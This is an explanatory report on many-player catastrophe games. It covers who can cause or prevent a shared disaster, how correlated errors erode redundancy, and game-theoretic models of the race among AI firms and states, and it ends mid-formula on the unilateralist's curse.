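# Many-player catastrophe games: who can cause or prevent harm alone, and what follows for coordination

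## Who can cause a catastrophe and who can prevent it

A many-player catastrophe game is a mathematical model in which several actors choose separately and their combined choices determine whether a disaster strikes all of them. The actors may be governments, companies, laboratories or neighbours. Researchers use these models to think about nuclear weapons, disease eradication, the climate and, more recently, the race to build advanced AI. The kind of cooperation needed depends largely on how many actors it takes to cause the disaster. If one is enough, safety requires restraint from everyone, but if it takes all of them, any single actor can prevent it. People easily confuse these situations because they can describe the same danger by what the actors do or by what they fail to do.

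### A small game

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) imagines two tenants of a duplex that the builder may have made from extremely flammable materials. Both tenants like candles. If the materials are that flammable, one lit candle will burn down the whole duplex, and both tenants will lose everything they own. Conitzer wrote the story with AI companies in mind, but it can also introduce the basic terms of game theory.

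The players are the tenants, and each has two actions, to light candles or not. Every combination of actions gives each tenant a payoff, a number for how good the result is for that tenant. In this example, candlelight is worth 1, and the expected loss from fire (the loss multiplied by the chance that the house is flammable) is 1.5. If neither tenant lights candles, both get 0. If one does, that tenant gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the neighbour, who bears the risk without the candlelight, gets −1.5. If both do, each gets −0.5, because the house can burn down only once.

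A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The house game has two equilibria in which each tenant makes a definite choice. When both refrain, a tenant who starts lighting candles lowers their payoff from 0 to −0.5. When both light candles, a tenant who stops lowers their payoff from −0.5 to −1.5, because they lose the candlelight while the neighbour's candle keeps the risk the same. Both tenants lighting candles is therefore stable, even though both would be better off if neither did.

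A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Neither tenant has one here, because each tenant's best choice depends on what the neighbour does. If the expected loss fell to 0.5, lighting candles would become dominant. A tenant who lit them would get 0.5 instead of 0 if the neighbour was careful, and 0.5 instead of −0.5 if the neighbour was careless.

### Counting dangerous choices

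A k-of-n catastrophe happens when at least k of n actors take a dangerous action or neglect a protective one. Engineers use a similar concept. *Redundancy analysis using lcm-filtrations* (2025) defines a "k-out-of-n:F system" (F for failure) as one that fails whenever at least k of its n components fail. Some engineers count working components instead. In *Reliability of Series and Parallel Systems with Correlated Nodes* (2016), a k-of-n system is one in which k components must work, so n-of-n is the fragile arrangement and 1-of-n the robust one. In this report, k always counts the dangerous choices.

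When k = 1, the game is an any-one-can-cause game. The candle house is an example with n = 2. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) give a real example in *It Only Takes One*. A single team of researchers synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome, which imposed publication on everyone, including researchers who might have held back for fear of misuse. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use the same structure to model two competing firms. Once the more advanced firm's capabilities pass a safety threshold, both firms risk a common disaster, and the danger grows as those capabilities rise further above the threshold.

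When k = n, the situation is an any-one-can-prevent game. The catastrophe needs every actor, and a single exception averts it.

If a catastrophe happens when at least k of n actors make the dangerous choice, any n − k + 1 actors can guarantee safety by abstaining, because at most k − 1 actors remain. If only n − k abstain, the other k could still cause the catastrophe. With ten actors, guaranteeing safety requires all ten to abstain when k = 1, eight when k = 3, and one when k = 10.

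An actor is decisive when its choice, given what the others do, settles whether the catastrophe happens, which is the case exactly when k − 1 of the others have chosen dangerously. In the candle house, a tenant is decisive only if the neighbour is careful. The bad equilibrium therefore holds, because when both light candles, neither can save the house by stopping alone. In an any-one-can-prevent game, an actor is decisive only if everybody else has chosen dangerously. *Not efficient but payoff dominant* (Bolle and Spiller, 2016) bases its whole analysis of threshold games on the probability that a player is decisive. A self-interested player takes a protective action only when the benefit, multiplied by this probability, at least equals what the player gives up by acting.

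### Four descriptions, two games

Everyday language has at least four ways of describing such dangers. Each case here has four actors. *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games* (Spiller and Bolle, 2017) also uses the emergency call and the dyke as examples.

| Situation | If everyone stays passive | What brings the disaster | Dangerous choices needed (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
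| Four tenants share a flammable house | Safe | One tenant lights candles | 1 |
| Four farms share a well in a drought | Safe | All four farms irrigate | 4 |
| Four witnesses see an accident | Disaster | Nobody calls for help | 4 |
| Four villages each keep up one section of a dyke | Disaster | One village neglects its section | 1 |

The house and the dyke have the same payoff structure, although the house needs everybody to do nothing and the dyke needs everybody to work. Suppose upkeep costs each village 4 and a sound dyke is worth 10 to each. A village that does its part gets 6 if all the others do theirs and −4 if any does not. A village that neglects its section gets 0, because the dyke fails. Now suppose we describe the same dyke with neglect as the action. Neglect saves a village 4, and each village loses 10 in a flood. A village that does its part gets 0 if all the others do too and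 −10 if any does not, while a village that neglects its section gets 4 − 10 = −6. Every payoff is 6 lower than in the first description, which does not change how any village ranks the outcomes, so the equilibria are the same. The second description matches the candle house, where whoever takes the dangerous action gains privately, but everybody suffers a loss if even one player takes it.

The well and the accident match in the same way. If calling for help lowers a witness's payoff by 4 and a rescue raises every witness's payoff by 10, each witness saves 4 by staying silent, and they all lose the 10 only if all four stay silent. Irrigation likewise gives each farm a small gain and causes a large shared loss only if all the farms irrigate.

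Bolle and Spiller state the general rule for turning a game about producing something good into a game about avoiding something bad without changing the incentives. The rule, which they call a strategically neutral transformation, swaps the names of "contributing" and "not contributing", replaces the threshold k by n − k + 1, and shifts the payoffs so that the new passive outcome counts as zero. Of the protective games, economists call the dyke a weakest-link good, a shared benefit for which the smallest individual contribution sets the level (Hirshleifer 1983, *From weakest-link to best-shot*). They call the accident a volunteer's dilemma, in which one actor's sacrifice saves everyone and each would rather another made it.

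Bolle and Spiller tested whether people treat the two descriptions alike. They put 160 subjects in groups of four, half of them playing for a shared benefit and half facing a shared loss, at every threshold from one to four. Subjects refrained from the harmful act about as often as they contributed in the equivalent benefit game. Players with the smaller stakes contributed 74% of the time when the benefit needed all four of them, and refrained 70% of the time when a single act would harm all four. None of the eight comparisons between the two versions showed a significant difference.

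Other experiments found that the description does affect play. Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman (1998), in *Public good provision and public bad prevention*, ran a threshold game for twenty rounds under both descriptions. Play was similar at first, but after about five rounds a gap opened and kept widening. Their groups stayed together throughout, whereas Bolle and Spiller reshuffled theirs every round, so habits within a group had more time to form. The effect is clearer in a game without a threshold. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, gave each of four players the use of 20 tokens. A player got back 0.4 for each token they put in the common pot and 1 for each token they kept, so keeping everything was the dominant strategy. In an online experiment with 704 Americans, people put in 52% of their tokens when the pot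 started empty, but left only 39% when it started full and they could only take out, even though the incentives were identical. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, and it is a reasonable first guess that people will behave the same under both, but they may take less care to preserve something than to build it.

### What the payoffs leave out

Payoff tables also omit facts that matter a good deal for safety, most importantly what happens if everybody stays passive. Tenants who are asleep, distracted or unaware of the danger do not light candles, so the house is safe, whereas the same inattention among villagers leads to floods. Conitzer finds the reckless equilibrium of the candle house odd because not lighting candles seems the natural starting point, and suggests that the tenants could only have drifted there. Perhaps they always used tiny, harmless candles and carried on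 out of habit when only large ones were for sale. The payoffs are the same whether a group starts out not lighting candles or lighting them out of habit, but the starting point may well decide which equilibrium the group ends up in.

The games also differ in which choices can be reversed. A tenant who refrained today can light a candle tomorrow, so restraint has to hold every day, and a single breach is enough. The researchers who would have kept the horsepox genome private could not undo its publication. By contrast, a witness who hesitates can often still call a minute later, and a village can repair in summer what it neglected in spring if the storm has not yet come.

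Where protection takes resources, a player may be willing to contribute but unable to afford it, and a richer neighbour may have to pay. A village without money cannot keep up its section of the dyke, whereas even the poorest tenant can leave a candle unlit. The arithmetic above doesn't capture this difference because it treats spending 4 on a dyke the same as forgoing a gain of 4.

Acts are also easier to see and to blame than omissions. A candle in the window is evidence of an act, but a silent witness looks just like someone who noticed nothing. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* points out that passivity can come from unawareness or lack of time as well as from preference. In the experiments of *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants judged omissions less wrong than the corresponding acts for eleven of twelve offences, and gave omissions significantly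 shorter prison terms, also for eleven of twelve. A threat of punishment that stops people from lighting candles may therefore do little to protect the dyke, even when the payoffs are equal.

The count of n − k + 1 abstentions assumes that only those who could cause the harm could prevent it. That assumption fails for laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 51 laboratories operating at the highest biosafety level in 2023, any of which could let a virus out. In its simulations of a virus like the original strain of the one that causes COVID-19, a single infected laboratory worker set off an outbreak of 50 or more infections 42% of the time. Weekly staff tests reduced this to 20%, on the optimistic assumptions that the test catches 80% of infections at its peak and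 that isolation follows within a day. A regulator or a funder could require such tests, though neither could cause a leak itself. Similarly, the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises at a fixed rate that neither firm controls, so whoever could make it rise faster is not among the players.

### How errors add up

Even actors who all mean to be careful can cause a catastrophe by mistake. Suppose each of n actors makes a dangerous mistake with probability p, independently of the others. When any one actor can cause a catastrophe, the group is safe only if nobody makes such a mistake, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that probability is about 9.6% with ten actors and about 63% with a hundred. To bring it down to 1% with a hundred actors, p could be no more than about one in ten thousand.

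In an any-one-can-prevent game, a catastrophe happens only if all n actors err, which has probability pⁿ. For ten actors at 1% each, this is 10⁻²⁰, or effectively zero. Most of the reduction in risk comes from raising k, the number of actors who must err, from one to two, which cuts the risk among ten actors from 9.6% to 0.43%.

An extra actor adds danger when any one actor can cause the catastrophe and adds protection when any one can prevent it, and the same person may be able to do both. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more security forces may produce less security. An extra guard is another person who has to fail before an intruder gets in, but that guard could also open the gate to one.

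Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, applied the any-one-can-cause formula to research on flu viruses altered to spread between mammals. American records showed four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories over ten years, the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, an 18% chance of at least one escape. With a rate of 2.4% per year, which they derived from an early government risk assessment for a planned facility in Kansas, the chance is 91%. The result therefore depends heavily on the rate, which is hard to estimate. The government later cut its estimate of the 50-year risk at the Kansas facility from over 70% to 0.11%. A committee of the National Research Council rejected the new number, partly because of how the assessors had treated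 "dependencies", the ways one failure makes another more likely.

Dependencies matter because the formulas above hold only for independent errors. Ten governments may trust the same faulty satellite, and ten laboratories may follow the same mistaken manual. Keep each actor's error rate at 1%, but let a tenth of it come from a shared cause that makes all ten err at once:

| Dangerous choices needed, of ten actors | All errors independent | A tenth of each actor's errors shared | All errors shared |
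|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.43% | 0.45% | 1% |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% | 1% |

Shared causes of error remove almost all of the apparent safety of the any-one-can-prevent game. If a shared cause makes every actor err once in a thousand times, the risk is at least one in a thousand, however many actors join. The any-one-can-cause game becomes slightly safer, because when errors occur together, there are more occasions on which nobody errs. When all errors are shared, either all ten actors err or none do, so the threshold no longer affects the risk.

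Some of the best measurements of how often errors are shared come from software, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews them. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard problems. A repetition of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial shared failure. In a further study of twelve AI models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

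*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports failure rates for pairs of AI agents that ran on the same model. One agent failed 39.4% of its missions and the other 37.2%. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed in 14.6% of missions, but both failed in 36.3%. In some of the tests one agent handed its work to the other, which would by itself produce joint failures. But even when the two agents worked in parallel on models from different vendors, the odds that one failed were about 18 times as high when the other had failed. A second agent's opinion is still worth having, but much less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

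## Why actors take a risk that any one of them can impose on all

Actors who can each cause a catastrophe alone may do so by mistake, but they may also knowingly accept the risk, even though they would suffer with everyone else. One reason is that an actor's benefit from the dangerous act exceeds the increase in its own expected losses. Another is that the actor expects someone else to take the risk anyway, in which case holding back protects nobody. Trust between the actors can remove the second reason but does not affect the first.

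### The lowest dyke

Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link good with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so everyone's protection X is the smallest of the individual dyke heights, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ).

Suppose the island has two inhabitants. Ada is nervous about the sea and would build 3 metres if Ben's dyke were at least as high, while Ben would never build more than 2. Neither gains anything by building higher than the other. If either builds 1 metre, the other does best to build 1 metre too. Every common height from 0 to 2 metres is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Hirshleifer expected the islanders to reach the highest, 2 metres. A height between 2 and 3 metres would be best for the two of them together, but Ben has no reason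 to build that high.

Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a textbook version with two choices. A dyke costs each islander 1, and each gets a benefit of 2 if both build. Both building is an equilibrium, and so is neither building. In a third equilibrium, each islander builds with probability one half, which leaves the other indifferent between building and not building, because a one-half chance of gaining 2 is worth exactly the cost of 1. Neither islander on Anarchia is tempted to free-ride, as they would be with most public goods, because an islander who doesn't build gets flooded along with the other. But both can still fail to build if each expects the other not to.

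Brooks objects that Anarchia is a poor example of its own theory, because Ada can wall in her whole plot, including the border with Ben. If the island is square and each owns half, her coast is as long as two sides of the square and the border is as long as one. Walling in the whole plot therefore costs her 50% more than protecting only the coast, but she no longer depends on Ben. Ben can then use the border wall too, so he only needs to build along his own coast, which is also two sides long. Together they pay for five sides of dyke instead of the four they would need if they cooperated, so cooperation saves money, but they can survive without it.

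Brooks also disputes other standard examples. Wartime convoys left stragglers behind, though they are said to have moved at the speed of the slowest ship, and the liner Queen Mary crossed most of the Atlantic alone, relying on speed. Enemies overran parts of the front in the First World War without the whole front collapsing. But Brooks goes too far in claiming that nobody builds bridges from chains. The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River hung from chains of steel bars, and it fell in 1967 after a single bar broke.

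A practical test of whether any one actor can really cause a catastrophe for all is whether the others can move out of danger. In Conitzer's story of the flammable duplex, the obvious objection is that a tenant can move away from a neighbour with candles. The story therefore assumes that the tenants always escape and only their belongings burn. Conitzer thinks moving away wouldn't work against a danger from very advanced AI, because people can't simply leave the planet, and if they could, the AI might follow them.

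When actors cannot leave, the least motivated one sets the level of safety. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows this for computer systems, whose security can depend on the least careful programmer or administrator. Suppose a working system is worth vᵢ to agent i, each unit of effort costs that agent cᵢ, and the system works with probability P(x), where x is the lowest effort anyone makes. Each agent adds effort until the next unit would cost them more than the extra reliability is worth to them. The agent with the lowest ratio of v to c stops first, and the others gain nothing by making more effort than that agent.

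Suppose a system works with probability P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lower of two agents' efforts. Both agents value the system at 10, but a unit of effort costs one of them 1 and the other 5. The first would stop at a reliability of 90% and the second at 50%, so even in the best equilibrium the system works only half the time. Maximising their combined payoff would give a reliability of 70%. Varian finds that when efforts add up instead, the agent with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work and everybody else free-rides.

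Adding agents makes a weakest-link system less reliable if they differ, because the chance grows that one of them finds care very burdensome. If they are identical, their number makes no difference, and the best equilibrium is as good as anything a planner could arrange. Varian also found that agents can easily reach the best equilibrium if they move one after another and each can see the earlier choices, because the first can safely choose the highest level of care that the others will match. When they move at the same time, they have to guess what the others will do, and groups in laboratory experiments often guess badly.

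Compensating victims can make failure more likely. An agent who will be fully compensated for any failure has no reason to take care, and in a weakest-link system one careless agent is enough to cause a failure. Varian instead recommends a negligence rule, under which only those who fall short of a set standard of care have to pay. If the standard is published, everyone also knows which of the many equilibria to expect.

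### Two players and a button

On Anarchia the careful choice costs money, while in Conitzer's game the dangerous choice brings a profit, which gives that game's players a motive to take the risk even when they trust each other. Conitzer's game is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which then builds a better one still. At an October 2026 meeting held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, some participants called the decision to start this process a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each player does better by making the harmful choice, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither made it. Other participants disputed that description.

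Conitzer gives each of two players a button that starts the process. Pressing it is worth 1 to the player who presses and 0 to the other, but does expected damage r to each. If the damage adds up, two presses do expected damage 2r to each player. If instead either every such process ends in disaster or none does, a second press adds no risk and the expected damage stays at r. The table gives the payoffs to one player.

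| Damage | Both press | Only this player presses | Only the other presses | Neither presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up, r = 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Adds up, r = 3/4 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Adds up, r = 3/2 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| One shared hazard, r = 3/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the damage adds up and r is 1/4, pressing is dominant and leaves both players better off than if neither had pressed. At 3/4, pressing is still dominant, but both players end up worse off than if neither had pressed, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 3/2, pressing hurts the player who does it more than it helps them, so refraining is dominant and the players need no agreement. Conitzer writes that most people at the meeting would have put r even higher.

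With one shared hazard, r = 3/2 gives the same payoffs as the candle house, and so the same two equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Restraint corresponds to hunting the stag, which is best if both hunters do it and worst for a hunter who does it alone.

A common argument for racing, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up as "if we don't build it, then they will", makes sense only in the stag hunt. There, if the other player presses, the risk exists anyway, so one may as well have the benefits. When each press adds its own damage, the other player's press doesn't change the harm done by one's own, so "they will" is no reason to press. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that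 make a race attractive, namely that the winner gains a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also make it extremely dangerous, because racing raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI.

Conitzer suspects that the truth lies somewhere between damage that adds up and damage that doesn't. Independent risks fall between the two, because a disaster can happen only once. Suppose each press has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 3. The first press adds 1.5 to the expected loss, but the second adds only 0.75, since half the time the loss has already occurred. If pressing brings a benefit of 1, nobody would press alone, yet each would press if the other did, as in the candle house. Now suppose each press has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 150, and the benefit is still 1. The first press adds 1.5 to the expected loss and the second adds 1.485, so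 refraining is dominant. Two people who agree on the expected damage from a single press may therefore be in different games if one fears a likely moderate disaster and the other an unlikely enormous one.

### From two players to many

Suppose each of n actors can gain b from a dangerous act, and each act lowers everyone's payoff by r. Acting changes an actor's own payoff by b − r whatever the others do, so acting is the dominant strategy when b exceeds r. If all of them act, each ends up with b − nr, which is a loss when r exceeds b/n. So when r is between b/n and b, each actor gains by acting, but all of them lose if everyone acts. With b = 1, this range widens from 0.5 to 1 for two actors to 0.01 to 1 for a hundred. At r = 0.3, two actors who both act gain 0.4 each, while ten who all act lose 2 each. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because an actor who is certain that everyone else will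 refrain still gains by acting.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a version of the game in which AI companies choose how fast to go. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them own. Each company considers the danger to its own stake but not to its rivals', and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. In the calibrated model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. This rise comes entirely from the companies' incentives, because Gan holds the total danger at any given common speed constant as companies join. A common rule on speed, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would lower the probability to 6%.

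With three companies, the risk would fall from 75% to 12% if speed no longer affected who won the prize. It would fall to 33% if they still competed for the prize but each counted the full damage from its own research. Competition and neglect of others' losses thus reinforce each other. The percentages deserve little weight because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that three companies would race at the speed the scenario assumes.

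Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that the number of firms matters. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

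Now replace the separate damages with one shared loss L, larger than b, which everyone suffers if anybody acts. As in the candle house, "all refrain" and "all act" are both equilibria. No other combination of definite choices is stable, because a player who acts alone would rather stop, and once two have acted, everyone else would rather join them.

Which equilibrium an actor should prepare for depends on its confidence in the others. Suppose each of them refrains with probability q, independently. All n − 1 refrain with probability qⁿ⁻¹. Acting yields b − L for certain, while refraining yields −L with probability 1 − qⁿ⁻¹ and 0 otherwise. Refraining is at least as good when

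qⁿ⁻¹ ≥ b/L.

In the candle house b/L is 1/1.5, or 2/3, so a tenant should refrain from lighting candles only if the neighbour is at least 67% likely to refrain too. With ten tenants, each of the other nine has to be at least 95.6% likely to refrain. A tenant who is 95% sure of each neighbour is only 63% sure of all nine, so does better to light the candles. The fifty-fifty equilibrium of the dyke game follows from the same condition, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. The table shows how reliable each of the others must be.

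| Shared loss L | 2 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the private gain | 0.67 | 0.956 | 0.996 |
| 10 times the private gain | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.977 |
| 100 times the private gain | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.955 |

Two actors who both fear a very large loss need hardly any trust in each other, but a hundred actors need nearly perfect trust even when the loss is a hundred times the gain, because small doubts about each of them add up. This calculation is too pessimistic when the others' choices are correlated. If all nine neighbours obey the same rule or read the same warning, the chance that all of them refrain may be close to q, the chance that any one of them does. This is one reason to want treaties and conditional pledges.

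When there are many actors, separate risks also behave like a shared one, because each further act adds less to the total chance of disaster. Suppose each act has an independent 10% chance of destroying something worth 20 to everyone, and gives the actor a private gain of 1. A lone actor should refrain, since acting brings an expected loss of 2 for a gain of 1. But if nine others have already acted, the disaster has probably happened, and a tenth act adds an expected loss of only 0.77 to the person taking it, which is less than the gain. It is therefore an equilibrium for all ten to act, with an average net loss of about 12 each. It is also an equilibrium for all ten to refrain.

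### Whether a larger catastrophe deters

Even the threat of a very large disaster may not make self-interested actors refrain, because each compares what it would give up by refraining with the loss multiplied by how much refraining lowers the probability of that loss. If damages add up, refraining always removes the actor's own contribution, so a large enough r makes refraining dominant. With a shared hazard, refraining helps only if everyone else refrains too. If it doesn't lower the probability at all, the size of the loss doesn't affect the decision.

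It does drop out in the model of Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states race to deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe. The leader then takes most of a prize V, and the follower gets a share S of it. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

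The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because states within it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

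Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system is safe with probability 0.8, deployment costs 10 and the loss D is 100. The suicide region then runs from V = 12.5 to V = 37.5. At V = 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each state races to lead. If D were 1,000, the region would run from 12.5 to 262.5. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss, and it doesn't deter deployment anywhere in that range.

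Tan's comparison deliberately leaves out the payoff of 0 that both states would get if neither deployed. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will accelerate by default, so a state that waits will simply watch the other deploy. In the trust condition, this means that q is zero, and no finite L is large enough to satisfy it. Likewise, in the candle house, the severity of the fire doesn't affect the choice of a tenant whose neighbour is certain to light candles. Tan contrasts this with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first.

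Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much the choice depends on the payoff from waiting. If a state can preserve the peace by holding back, its payoff from waiting is about 0. With the numbers above, and π now the chance that a first strike succeeds, striking is better than waiting only if the prize exceeds 37.5. This threshold rises with D.

The cancellation also requires both states to be equally safe. Suppose a state believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. The rival's deployment would add 10 to the expected loss, which is as much as the state loses by deploying first, so any prize justifies going first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the states that most fear a catastrophe may hurry the most if they trust themselves more than their rivals. By the same formula, a state that considers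 itself less safe than its rival has a reason to hold back, though few governments or companies seem likely to see themselves that way.

A serious accident could slow the race by itself, although Tan predicts that it would not, since a higher estimate of D changes nothing. An accident that frightened both states could also change what each expects of the other, and a modest rise in q is enough to slow the race when there are only two actors and the loss is large.

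Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about the same kind of contest. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, so W measures the winner's advantage. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the researchers base on expert surveys, while a pausing state that wins causes none. The more capable state is more likely to win, and racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses. A number σ measures how uncertain the outcome is.

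Pausing is a state's best reply to a pausing rival once C passes one threshold, and its best reply to a racing rival once C passes another. When the two states are equally capable, the formulas give these values:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | C below 2.2 | 2.2 to 53 | above 53 |
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
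| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the outcomes into four strategic worlds. In Preemption, only a race is stable. In Trust, racing and pausing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever the other does or, if one is well ahead, the laggard follows the leader in pausing. In Subversion, which needs a clear leader, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Both states race when C is below 0.97, only the laggard races when C is between 0.97 and 3.7, and both pause when C is above 3.7.

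A large loss deters states from racing in this model because a state that pauses can still win, and its victory is safe. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and equal capabilities, a state that pauses against a racing rival wins 18% of the time, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If the loss, C, is large enough, even this small reduction justifies giving up much of the chance of victory. At σ = 0.05 the pausing state wins only 5% of the time, and C has to exceed 53 before it pauses alone. If a pausing state could never win, no C would be large enough, which is Tan's result.

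The two papers disagree mainly about what a state achieves by holding back. In Tan's model it achieves nothing, because the rival deploys at the same risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state may win safely while it "pauses", and if both pause, somebody still wins at no risk. This describes two very careful development programmes rather than a moratorium, which would leave nobody with superintelligence. The assumption makes pausing look like less of a sacrifice than it would be, and it gives a lone pausing state more influence over the danger than it would have. The finding that mutual restraint can be stable depends less on this assumption, because the candle house has such an equilibrium without any safe winner. Roussel and colleagues expect that more than two players would shrink the range in which pausing is rational, as the trust condition also implies.

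They also argue that growing alarm about AI is moving the world towards the range where pausing is in a state's interest. Their evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. Such polls show that people worry, but they don't measure C, which is how governments weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory.

It also matters whether ruin falls on everyone or only on those who take the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a two-player race in which unsafe development can wipe out the developer's own winnings. Each player gets 59 if both are always safe. A safe player facing an unsafe one gets only 5.4, but keeps it even if the other is ruined. If p is the probability of ruin, the unsafe player expects 121.6 × (1 − p) against a safe rival and 68 × (1 − p) against another unsafe one. If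 these are the only two strategies, only unsafe development is stable when p is below 0.515, only safe development is stable when p is above 0.921, and both are stable in between.

A risk deters people far better when it ruins only those who take it than when it ruins everyone. If ruin also wiped out the careful player's payoff of 5.4, that player would expect 5.4 × (1 − p), which is less than the 68 × (1 − p) expected from being reckless at every p below 1. Mutual recklessness would then remain an equilibrium however likely ruin became.

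Actors who can watch each other and adjust may restrain themselves even when they share a danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms both face a danger once the leader passes a safety threshold, which rises at speed g. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. When the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race. Between that value and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with the threshold. Above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium.

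The upper limit exists because a leader that slows down makes both firms safe until the other catches up, even if the other never stops racing. In one example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a danger of 0.9, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A slight leader facing such a rival gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival draws level and then racing, so it narrowly prefers to race. If the rival were willing to slow down in turn, the same leader would keep pace with safety. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, restraint at intermediate levels of danger survives only if the delay is short, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival responds.

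## When one actor's judgement or preference decides for everyone

In the candle house and the AI races, actors take a shared risk because they gain from it or expect others to take it anyway. An act that any one actor can carry out on behalf of all may also go ahead because the actors judge it differently, even when they all mean well. Or it may go too far because they want different things. In both cases, the most extreme member of the group determines the outcome.

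### The most optimistic judge

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost 1°C. All twenty may have cared only about the common good. The unilateralist's curse is that well-meaning actors who judge separately tend to act too often when any one of them can act for all.

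In the mathematical model, the act has a true value V, which is the same whoever carries it out and which nobody knows. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If the act is harmful, so that V is negative, an actor correctly refrains when the error is smaller than −V, which has probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one actor goes ahead is

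1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

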